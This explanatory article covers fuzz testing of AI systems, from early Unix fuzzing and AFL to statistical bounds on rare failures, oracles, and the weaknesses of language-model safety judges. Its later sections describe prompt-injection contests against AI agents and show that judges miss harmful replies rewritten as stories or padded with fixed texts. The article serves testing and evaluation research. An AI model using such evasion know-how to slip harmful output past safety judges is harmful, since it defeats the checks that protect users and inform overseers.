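# Fuzzing AI systems: how automated testing with randomised inputs finds failures, and what it misses

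## What is fuzzing, and which parts of an AI system can it test?

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, is an automated way of testing software. A program called a fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs, many of them random or malformed, runs the system on each one, and records the inputs that make it fail. Programmers first used it to crash ordinary software such as text editors and image viewers. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also used it to test trained AI models, the software that runs those models, and vehicles and other machines that models control.

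Security researchers tend to define fuzzing more narrowly. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines it as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond what the program expects, and fuzz testing as doing so to find security bugs. The paper adds that the inputs need not be chosen at random. People who fuzz AI systems use the term more broadly. A fuzzer for software that recognises road signs may do no more than darken a photograph, and it looks for wrong answers, whether or not they matter for security.

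### From line noise to a method

Fuzzing got its name at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. Barton Miller, a computer scientist there, was working from home one stormy night that autumn over a dial-up telephone line, and the rain was adding stray characters to what he typed. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed common utilities of Unix, the operating system on his office computer, as he recalls in his *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book* (2008). This led him to give his graduate class a project to write a generator of random characters, feed its output to as many utilities as possible, and work out what kind of input broke them. He called the generator "fuzz" because he wanted a word that suggested random, unstructured data. Of the three groups of students who took on the project, only Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So got any crashes, and they got many.

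In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989; in print 1990) tested 88 utilities across seven versions of Unix. They fed the utilities random streams of 1,000 to 100,000 characters, with and without unprintable characters. Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung on the six versions they tested broadly; they tried only one program on the seventh. IBM's version was a commercial release that had already gone through testing, but 12 of its 49 utilities still failed.

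One of their crashes shows how random input can expose bugs by producing strings that a tester would probably not think to try. The string `!o%8f` crashed csh, a program that reads typed commands. The exclamation mark tells csh to repeat the last command beginning with "o%8f". There was no such command, so csh put the string into an error message and passed the message to a printing routine, which interpreted `%8f` as an instruction to print a decimal number that csh had not supplied.

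They acknowledged that their standard of failure was crude. A program passed if it ended normally, whatever it had printed. They also wrote that they could not estimate how many bugs remained after testing. Specialists in software testing disliked the lack of a formal model, and Miller would reply that he was just trying to find bugs.

### The loop, on a toy program

Miller's generator did not learn anything from one test to the next, while most modern fuzzers do. Take a toy calculator that accepts exactly three characters, such as `8+2`. It checks that the first and last are digits, then adds or divides according to the middle one, and prints an error message for anything else. The programmer forgot about division by zero, so `8/0` crashes it. A fuzzer with no knowledge of arithmetic can find the bug like this:

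1. **Choose a seed.** A seed is a starting input from which the fuzzer makes new ones. Here the only seed is `8+2`.
2. **Mutate it.** The fuzzer picks one of the three positions at random and puts one of the 95 printable characters there, which might give `8+k`.
3. **Run the target.** The calculator receives `8+k` and prints its error message.
4. **Apply the oracle.** The oracle is the rule that decides whether a test has exposed a failure. In this case the rule is "did the program crash or hang?", and an error message is neither.
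5. **Keep or discard the input.** `8+k` made the calculator run its error-handling code for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. `8+5` runs only code that earlier tests had already reached, so the fuzzer throws it away. When `8/2` turns up, it runs the division code for the first time and becomes a seed too.
6. **Repeat.** One more replacement turns `8/2` into `8/0`. The calculator crashes, and the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine.

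A campaign is one run of this loop against one target, with a fixed budget of time, tests or money. Coverage measures how much of the target the tests have exercised. A coverage-guided fuzzer follows the rule in step 5.

That rule greatly reduces the number of tests needed. A fuzzer that picks all three characters at random hits a combination that triggers the bug (any digit, a slash, a zero) with probability 10/95³, or about once in 86,000 tests. With the rule, the fuzzer needs two lucky changes, each with a 1 in 285 chance per test on the right seed, so it needs about 570 such tests on average. A real campaign also uses tests on dead ends like `8+k`. If the bug needed one more exact character, the random search would take 95 times as many tests, but the guided search would need only a few hundred more on the right seeds.

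Michał Zalewski, a security researcher at Google, brought coverage guidance into general use with American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free fuzzer he released in 2013. In the *Historical Notes* of AFL++, AFL's successor, he credits work from 2007 by Tavis Ormandy, who used coverage to pick good seeds, and Jared DeMott, whose fuzzer tried to get as much coverage as possible from a single file. AFL instead counts how often the program jumps from each block of code to the next, sorts the counts into eight ranges, and keeps any input that produces a jump or a range that no earlier input produced. When Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues replaced AFL's parts one at a time in *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, this search for novelty regularly found more bugs than the alternatives. Some of AFL's other features seemed to be there out of habit.

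Zalewski's *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) demonstrates the rule on a real program. He gave AFL one seed, a text file containing the word "hello", and a target that reads JPEG images. The target rejected the file. It also rejected a version with a different first byte, but ran slightly different code in doing so, and AFL therefore kept that version. Changing the second byte then completed the marker that opens every JPEG file. After about six hours on an eight-core machine and hundreds of millions of runs, AFL had produced a valid JPEG, a blank image three pixels wide.

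According to the same post, the trick fails when a program compares a whole password in one go, because a half-right guess runs the same code as a wrong one and the fuzzer gets no signal that it is close. In his manual for the tool, *american fuzzy lop*, Zalewski lists encryption and checksums as similar obstacles.

### How much the fuzzer can see

Researchers sort fuzzers by how much of the target they can observe. A **black-box** fuzzer, such as Miller's, observes only inputs and outputs. A **grey-box** fuzzer, such as AFL, also uses partial information from inside the target that takes little computation to collect, usually coverage. A **white-box** fuzzer analyses the program itself. On the toy calculator, it would identify the conditions that lead to the crash (middle character a slash, last character a zero) and use a solver to find an input that meets them, instead of relying on chance.

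White-box analysis is slow, and Zalewski argues in the *Historical Notes* that a technique is not worth using if it makes each test ten times likelier to find a bug but a hundred times slower to run. Manès and colleagues warn that the boundaries between the classes are unclear in practice, since black-box tools may collect some information about their runs and white-box tools often approximate. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) still uses the same three classes, and attributes the weakness of black-box fuzzing to the tiny chance that a random change satisfies a narrow condition.

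The same distinction applies to AI. Someone who can only type prompts into a company's chatbot has black-box access, while the company's engineers can inspect the system's internals.

### Why a neural network rarely crashes when it is wrong

A neural network's computation is mostly arithmetic. To classify a photograph of a road sign, the network starts with a list of numbers for the brightness of each pixel. It multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results, called activations, go to the next layer, which repeats the process with different weights. The last layer gives a score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The weights are set by a training algorithm rather than by hand. The algorithm runs the network on many labelled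 examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

Such a network has no line of code about stop signs. If it gives a muddy stop sign a score of 0.7 for "speed limit" and 0.2 for "stop", the computer has carried out the same multiplications and additions as it would for a correct answer. The output is a valid list of numbers, so the wrong answer doesn't cause a crash. Crashes do happen, but mostly because the surrounding software received data in the wrong shape or ran out of memory. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, work in much the same way on text. Their scores rank possible next words, and the computer produces a false sentence with the same kind of arithmetic as a true one.

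This breaks the loop in two places. The oracle in step 4 stops working, just as it would have if the toy calculator had printed 5 for `8/2`. Miller's test had the same gap, but Unix utilities crash fairly often. The rule in step 5 also works poorly, because nearly every photograph runs the same lines of code, so almost no input counts as new. Some researchers therefore measure coverage over activations instead, which is called neuron coverage.

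### The parts of an AI system

The model is only one part of a working AI system, and much of the rest is ordinary software that can crash.

| Part | What it does | What a fuzzer varies | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Turns an input into an answer, using its weights | Images, sound, text, prompts | A wrong or unstable answer, or text that safety training should prevent |
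| Libraries | Supply the mathematical operations that models use (PyTorch and TensorFlow are the best known) | Calls to those operations, with odd sizes and values | A crash, a wrong number, a security hole |
| Compilers | Translate a model into fast instructions for a particular chip | Small artificial models | A crash, or a translated model that computes something different |
| Inference engine | Runs a trained model and serves its answers to many users at once | Requests, their order and their settings | A crash, a stall, an answer that the model would not give elsewhere |
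| Complete application | Joins models to sensors, tools and other software | Traffic scenes, conversations, the results that tools return | A collision, a broken rule, a harmful action |

A failure can appear in one part of an AI system but start in another. If a car misreads a sign, its model may be badly trained, or a compiler may have translated a good model incorrectly. Testing the model by itself would not reveal the compiler's error.

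### What counts as fuzzing, and how much of it there is

Several other kinds of testing look similar. Suppose a bank wants to know whether anyone can talk its chatbot into revealing account details.

- In red teaming by hand, a tester might spend an afternoon posing as a branch manager who has lost a password, and adjust the story as the replies come in.
- In an attack that optimises one input, a researcher takes a single prompt and uses the model's weights to calculate which characters to add so that this prompt succeeds.
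- With a fixed benchmark, the bank puts the same 500 questions to every new version of the chatbot and compares the scores.

A fuzzer might start from a few dozen prompts, mutate them into thousands of variants, check every reply with a program, and build the next round from the variants that came closest to causing a failure. Fuzzing overlaps with optimised attacks and red teaming, since an optimised attack can serve as a fuzzer's mutation step and a red team can use a fuzzer as one of its tools.

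Researchers who surveyed work on fuzzing AI systems, in a preprint posted in August 2026 before peer review, had to define what counts as fuzzing an AI system. They included a study only if it had a recognisable loop of generating inputs, running the target, monitoring it and reporting failures. They excluded work that uses AI to fuzz ordinary software, and attacks that only optimise an input. Their search of five scholarly databases covered January 2015 to February 2026 and returned 3,905 records. Filtering and manual screening left 45 papers, and following references and citations added another 167, which suggests that much of this work is not called fuzzing. Further checks reduced the total to 125 studies.

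Of the 125 studies, 59 tested trained models, 38 libraries or frameworks, 14 compilers and 13 complete systems, and one tested both a model and a complete system. Inference engines have no class of their own; the authors put runtime software in the same class as compilers. Only 26 studies used crashes or exceptions as an oracle. The earliest four studies date from 2018, and the yearly number had reached 29 by 2025.

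The counts by target are probably roughly right, but the exact numbers are uncertain. Two language models drafted the classifications, and people then checked them against the papers. The first and second checkers initially agreed on 144 of 208 candidate papers (69%). Their disagreements included what a study's main target was and whether the study counted as fuzzing. The counts also measure where researchers have looked, which is a poor guide to where the bugs are, because a single compiler defect can affect every model compiled with it.

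## How many more cases can a fuzzer test than people can?

A fuzzer's main advantage over human testers is that it runs more tests. How many more depends mostly on how long each test takes, and ordinary programs run quickly. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use, and it completed 973 million tests, or about 1,600 a second. At the time, Google's OSS-Fuzz service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects.

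Language models are far slower, because they generate text piece by piece. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes FUEL, a fuzzer for deep-learning libraries in which a language model uses the results of earlier tests to write new ones. Each round took 24 seconds on average, or about 150 rounds an hour. The whole evaluation cost $40.89 in model fees, about $0.39 per bug. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers the fuzzing of PDF readers, reports more than 60 seconds per test when a language model writes every test. Its tool, PDFuzzer, uses a model for only part of the work and produces 3 to 20 tests a second. A full run cost $61 to $92 in model fees, depending on the model, compared with $76 to $175 when the model wrote everything.

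In both projects, a language model writes the tests and the target is ordinary software. When the target is a language model, answering each prompt also takes time, and the fuzzer may call another model to judge the answer.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that provides the best recent count for people. Participants attacked 13 models acting as AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them take actions. They hid instructions in material the agent would read, to try to make it do something harmful. Over two weeks of main rounds, 464 people held 271,588 chats, about 585 each, and produced 8,648 successful attacks, not counting duplicates. The table shows how long other methods would take to produce the same number of tests.

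| How the tests are produced | Speed | Time to reach 271,588 |
|---|---|---|
| AFL on an image library (Böhme) | About 1,600 a second | 3 minutes |
| PDFuzzer (*From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities*) | 3 to 20 a second | 4 to 25 hours |
| 464 people (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*) | About 19,000 a day | 2 weeks |
| One copy of FUEL, counting one test per round (*May the Feedback Be with You!*) | One every 24 seconds | 76 days |
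| A language model writing every test for a PDF reader (*From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities*) | One every 60 to 90 seconds | 6 to 9 months |

So a single fuzzer with a language model in its loop can be slower than a crowd of volunteers, but its owner can run more copies. Six copies of FUEL would keep up with all 464 people. This compares only speed, because a chat aimed at a particular agent is a very different test from a call to a software library.

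### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000 prompts of some kind, and each test is an independent random draw from those prompts. Write *p* for the failure rate, here 0.0001. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all *n* tests pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is

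1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a failure, a team that tries 1,000 random prompts has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 10,000 tests the chance is still only 63%, although the expected number of failures is exactly one. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 tests.

The same formula can bound the failure rate when a campaign finds no failures. Setting the chance of a clean run, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 30,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, though the true rate may be much lower or zero.

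Such a bound is less reassuring the more people use the system. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a billion queries would produce 100,000 failures. Lowering the upper bound to one failure per billion queries would take three billion tests without a failure. AFL could run that many on libjpeg-turbo in about three weeks, but a chatbot that answered one prompt a second would need 95 years. The result also depends on the definition of failure, and the 2026 paper repeats its calculation with three definitions: harmful replies only, then also replies that should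 have been refusals, then also gibberish.

Measuring how often a rare failure happens takes more tests than showing that it can happen. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 runs of one fine-tuned model. The 95% interval is about 3.5 to 16 failures per 100,000, so even after that many runs, the upper end is more than four times the lower. At the reported rate, a batch of 512 runs, a size the paper uses for other measurements, would contain a failure only about 4% of the time.

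### Estimating how much is left to find

The rule of three uses only the number of tests, but a fuzzer can also record which kinds of behaviour have appeared and how often. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces a way of using this information to Alan Turing and his assistant I.J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War and devised estimates of the chance of an event that had never occurred. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests, which gives roughly the chance that the next test will show a new kind.

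This works because any completed test can be treated as if it came last. It would have shown something new only if no other test showed the same kind of behaviour, meaning its kind appears exactly once in the records. The share of such tests is the number of kinds seen once divided by *n*. If the next test comes from the same source as the others, that share is a reasonable guess at the chance that it will show something new.

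Böhme compared a fuzzing campaign to an ecologist's survey of insects in a rainforest, where most species are rare and many never turn up in the sample. In his libjpeg-turbo campaign, a "species" was roughly a path through the program's code, together with whether the program crashed. After 12 hours and 63.6 million tests, AFL had seen 447 paths exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a rate of one new path per 142,000 tests, which AFL would run in about a minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million tests, it had seen 95 paths exactly once, which gives a rate of one new path per 1.3 million tests, or about one every 15 minutes.

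AFL's display showed the time since the last new path, which happened to be 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark. Without the estimate, an operator would have wrongly thought that the campaign was becoming more productive.

AFL had found no crashes. A crash would count as a new kind of behaviour, so the chance that the next test causes one can't be higher than the chance that it shows something new. Böhme therefore uses the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the remaining risk. For crashes alone, the rule of three gives a tighter bound after 24 hours (about 1 in 42 million, against 1 in 1.3 million). The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it shows how fast the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour. A related formula estimates that the fuzzer could reach 5,408 paths in total. AFL had found about 98% of them after one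 day and 99.7% after seven.

The estimate can go badly wrong when one test covers many pieces of code. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program with a rarely used branch about 1,000 steps long. After 99 tests, four pieces of code have run exactly once, and the estimate is 0.04. The 100th test enters the long branch, which raises the count to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. Lee and Böhme propose counting the tests that contain any once-seen code instead of the pieces of code, which gives 3 out of 100 in this example. On eight real programs, the corrected estimate had about a fifth of the original's error, and a tester who relied on the original would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping.

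### Why each further bug costs more

If extra tests are easy to run, the obvious response to a campaign that has stopped finding bugs is to add machines. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how much this helps. They collected data from campaigns on almost 300 open-source programs, totalling more than four years of processor time, using AFL and LibFuzzer, another coverage-guided fuzzer. They simulated extra machines by dividing the time of each discovery by the number of machines, so a bug found after 64 minutes on one machine counts as found after one minute on 64. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, so the real returns would be lower.

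Extra machines found the same bugs much sooner. On a Google test suite of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, one machine needed 5 hours and 40 minutes to find what 512 simulated machines found in under a minute. Finding additional bugs in the same time was much harder. Each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of vulnerabilities, so each further vulnerability required exponentially more machines. In eight-minute campaigns on the test suite, this pattern accounted for 97% of the variation. Code coverage generally followed the same pattern or a worse one. On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines reached no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did.

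The detection formula explains most of this. Imagine a program with three bugs, triggered by 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 tests. A 95% chance of finding each takes about 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 tests respectively. Each further bug takes about ten times as many tests as the one before, because the fuzzer has already found the easier ones. Böhme and Falk found the same pattern when they simulated fuzzing programs with up to 1,000 bugs whose rates were spread out in a similar way. The pattern disappears if only one bug remains or if all bugs are equally likely to be triggered.

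Coverage guidance does not remove the problem, since both fuzzers used it. It made the toy calculator's bug much easier to find, but real programs have many bugs, and some remain much rarer than others. It's less clear how far the result applies to AI. Most of the programs came from OSS-Fuzz, where Böhme and Falk kept only those that ran more than 1,000 tests a second, and they counted vulnerabilities directly only in the 25-program suite. The data don't show how a language model's failures are distributed. If they also range from common to extremely rare, running ten times as many tests will reveal few additional failures, and at 24 seconds a test it will take a long time.

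### Forecasting failures at the scale of real use

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to forecast the results of the extra tests instead of running them. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in an ordinary test but still has a measurable chance of producing the harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and they forecast how high it will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

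1. **Measure each prompt.** For, say, 1,000 prompts, compute the probability of a particular harmful answer. A language model assigns a probability to every next word, so the tester can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence without waiting for it to appear.
2. **Rescale the results.** Each probability *p* becomes a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. **Fit a line to the worst cases.** Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Under fairly general conditions, the statistics of extreme values predict roughly a straight line.
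4. **Extend the line.** To forecast the worst of 100,000 prompts, read off the score that only 1 prompt in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back into a probability.

To illustrate the rescaling with invented numbers, suppose the worst 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻². Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks from 3 to 2, a factor of two-thirds. A straight line in step 3 means that it shrinks by the same factor for every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have an exponent of 1.33, or a probability of about 5%, and the worst of 100,000 would have a probability of about 13%, compared with 1% for the worst of the 1,000 tested.

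The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. The targets were two Anthropic models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both before safety training. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. For forecasts about the single worst prompt, 72% did across all the settings they tried. The average error for these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some were far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

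A model can give the same instructions in many wordings, so the probability of one fixed sentence is only a stand-in for the probability that the model gives those instructions. To address this, the researchers ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. But the test required at least a million replies, which brings back much of the sampling that the method was meant to avoid.

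Jones and colleagues list the main limits. A line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts were sampled. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, a much smaller step than from a test set to billions of daily queries. The test and "deployment" prompts came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not learn from the model's replies. The results are therefore good evidence that the most dangerous prompts follow a predictable curve within one source of prompts, but weak evidence that this holds for prompts from the public.

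Later methods take less computation to measure how often a single prompt leads to a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample replies from an unsafe model, which often produces harmful ones, and then correct for how much likelier it is than the target model to give each reply. If the unsafe model is 1,000 times likelier to give a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. They report estimating failure rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the target model, but repeatedly shift their sampling towards half-finished replies that seem likely to end in the failure. Both methods need someone to specify the failure in advance.

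### Where the assumptions fail

The detection formula and the rule of three assume that tests are independent, and a fuzzer's tests usually are not. Suppose a campaign turns 30 seed prompts into 1,000 variants each and finds no failures. If the variants behave independently, 30,000 tests without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. If all variants of a seed pass or fail together, the campaign amounts to 30 tests and the bound is 1 in 10. The bound for a real campaign lies somewhere in between, and it can't be worked out from the number of tests alone.

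Coverage guidance causes a further problem, because the fuzzer changes its inputs in response to what it finds. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias. The chance of hitting a given error rises during the campaign, so early records can lead to underestimates of the remaining risk. Böhme's libjpeg-turbo campaign shows the effect on coverage. Ten minutes in, AFL was forecast to cover 71.7% of the code by the 15-minute mark, but it covered 83.3%. One proposed remedy is to delay the estimate until the number of pieces of code seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, on the theory that feedback no longer matters much by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), published before there were results, sets out a plan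 to test that theory on programs whose reachable code is known.

Even perfect statistics would describe the fuzzer's inputs, not the users'. Böhme says in a footnote that all his claims hold only for inputs that AFL can make from its seeds and mutations. A chatbot fuzzer that keeps the prompts closest to causing failure will raise its own failure rate, so a rate of 5% in its log doesn't mean that 5% of customers will see a harmful reply. A fuzzer that rewrites English prompts can run for a month without finding a failure and still provide no evidence about prompts in Swahili. Jones and colleagues likewise say that methods that optimise a prompt can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

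A developer can narrow the gap by drawing test prompts from past conversations or from a small public trial, as Jones and colleagues suggest. This works for a model already in use, as long as people keep using it in the same way, but less well for a new product or against attackers who change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

### What people still do better

People produce tests slowly, but they decide what the tests are for. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a contest in which participants tried to cause harmful behaviours from a fixed list. In an earlier contest on the same platform, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), AI systems first judged each attack, and experts from the UK's AI Security Institute settled appeals that needed a closer look.

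People also change their approach in ways that a fixed set of mutations does not allow. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites studies that found people who attack chatbots outside the laboratory treat each prompt as a new puzzle and adapt as defences improve. A fuzzer that uses a language model to write its tests can imitate some of this, at the slower speeds in the table.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgement rather than replace it, partly because red teams have no standard definition of success. It also warns that badly designed automation can leave testers with fewer chances to develop their skills. The paper argues its case without measuring it, but its point about success applies to a fuzzer, which can count only what someone has programmed it to count. In the forecasting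 study, people chose the 19 substances, and more prompts about them would not have revealed a danger missing from the list.

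## How does a fuzzer know that an AI system has failed?

A fuzzer's failure count depends on its oracle, the check that decides whether each output is a failure. A trained model rarely crashes when it is wrong, so the oracle usually has to assess the answer itself. For example, to flag a chatbot that gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the fuzzer needs some way to tell that the dose is wrong. But a tester who had a program that could answer every question correctly would have little need for the chatbot. Software testers call the difficulty of judging whether an output is correct the oracle problem.

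*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and lists some partial solutions. Testers can check that the output meets a condition, such as that any year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4. They can also run the function twice on the same year and expect the same result, or compare it with another program that should agree. Suppose the programmer forgot that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so the function wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year. The divisibility check misses the bug because 1900 is divisible by 4, and running the function again gives the same wrong answer. Of these checks, only the comparison with another program can reveal the bug, and only if that program handles century years correctly.

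### Four kinds of oracle

The August 2026 survey of 125 studies on fuzzing AI systems sorted their oracles into four kinds. Written rules were the most common, with 44 studies, followed by differential testing (35), crash checks (26) and unexplained inconsistency (25). The counts total 130 because some studies used more than one kind.

A fuzzer can check for crashes without having the right answer to compare against. The fuzzer DocTer, for example, extracts from the documentation of deep-learning libraries what inputs their functions accept, calls the functions with generated inputs, and records severe failures such as crashes. This check rarely raises false alarms, but it misses every wrong number a function returns without crashing.

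Differential testing gives the same input to two or more systems that should agree, and flags any difference. DeepXplore, an early fuzzer for neural networks, looked for images on which several classifiers disagreed. If two classifiers read a sign as "stop" and a third reads it as "speed limit", at least one of them is wrong, and the fuzzer can detect this without anyone labelling the image. The method misses any mistake that all the systems share. It also needs some tolerance when it compares numbers, because two correct programs can round differently.

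Rules work best where people can say what must never happen. DriveFuzz tests a self-driving system in simulated traffic and checks whether the car breaks safety rules, for example by hitting something. It can detect a collision without having an ideal route for comparison. The survey also counts metamorphic relations as rules. These describe how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way.

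The remaining 25 studies flagged behaviour that looked odd, without a rule for what should have happened. DeepHunter changes an image slightly and reports it if the network's answer changes. This shows that the network is unstable around that image, but not which answer was wrong. The method is close to testing with a metamorphic relation, because the same inconsistency would break a rule if the tester had specified that a slightly darker photograph must get the same answer.

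### A metamorphic relation, worked through

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as a logical implication. For two inputs, it reads

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

Here *f* is the system under test, *x*₁ is the original input and *x*₂ is the altered one. A test fails when the inputs satisfy the relation *R*ᵢ but the outputs don't satisfy the relation *R*ₒ.

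In one example, GPT-4 had to decide whether one statement follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The relation was that GPT-4 should give the same answer for an input *x*₁ and its paraphrase *x*₂, written *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂).

1. The original input asked whether a man who was playing must be performing. GPT-4 answered "neutral". This was correct, because he could have been playing at home.
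2. The testing tool paraphrased the input, which made the left side of the relation true.
3. GPT-4 answered "entailment" to the paraphrase. The two answers differed, so the right side was false and the tool reported a failure.

The check did not require the correct answer, "neutral", so the tool could run it on any text. Other relations predict a change in the output. For example, when a system rates how positive or negative a text is, replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark should make the rating stronger.

 

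Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier papers, automated 36 of them, and ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a later article on the same experiments, reports rates of up to 80% for individual relations. When the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real failures.

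Ambiguous language causes many of the false alarms. Suppose a tool swaps words for synonyms and turns "she carried a light suitcase" into "she carried a bright suitcase". A model asked whether the suitcase was easy to lift should now change its answer, but the change would count as a failure under the relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off between weak relations, which miss important failures, and strict ones, which raise false alarms. Language models can propose new relations with little effort, but some are logically wrong despite sounding plausible.

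A relation also can't catch a consistent mistake. If GPT-4 had answered "entailment" both times, the test would have passed. Cho and colleagues found that tests with human-written answers caught more faults overall, but metamorphic tests caught some failures (11%, by their count) that those tests missed.

### Language models as judges

It is hard to write a simple rule that detects whether a chatbot's reply contains usable instructions for a crime, because that depends on the reply's meaning. Many testers therefore pass the request and the reply to a second language model, called a judge, which labels the reply safe or unsafe. Some judges are general chat models given a grading prompt that defines a failure. Others, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are trained specifically for the job.

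A judge can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured both errors for four judges on 100 replies, half of which had been labelled harmful by a majority of three people. They then had another language model rewrite the replies as stories while keeping the meaning. A person who labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the old labels gave them the same labels.

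| Judge | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | Missed when written as a story | Flagged when written as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 22% | 36% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each percentage is based on 50 replies, so one reply changes it by two percentage points and small differences mean little. Larger differences matter for fuzzing because a mutation that changes the style of a chatbot's answer can change the failure count even if the content is equally harmful.

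A judge's grading prompt can matter as much as the model used as the judge. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added short fixed texts to 600 replies without changing the replies. This barely affected most of the eight judges tested, but one added text made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". With a stricter grading prompt, that fell to 1.7%. Judges' verdicts also changed on 0.3% to 4.8% of replies when the identical input was graded again, so a small difference between two chatbots' failure rates may be noise from the judge.

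Improving a judge's prompt may not change what it counts as harmful. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested whether 13 judges would follow a changed policy, such as one that makes alcohol an unsafe topic, and found that they broadly kept their own idea of what is safe. This is a problem for a company whose rules are stricter or looser than usual. For example, a judge for a children's chatbot might pass a friendly reply about wine.

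The worst results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges with human labels on more than 6,000 answers to harmful requests. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%, the judges were right roughly 50% to 60% of the time. Two of them, HarmBench and Llama Guard 3, had scored 83% and 92% in the test by Eiras and colleagues.

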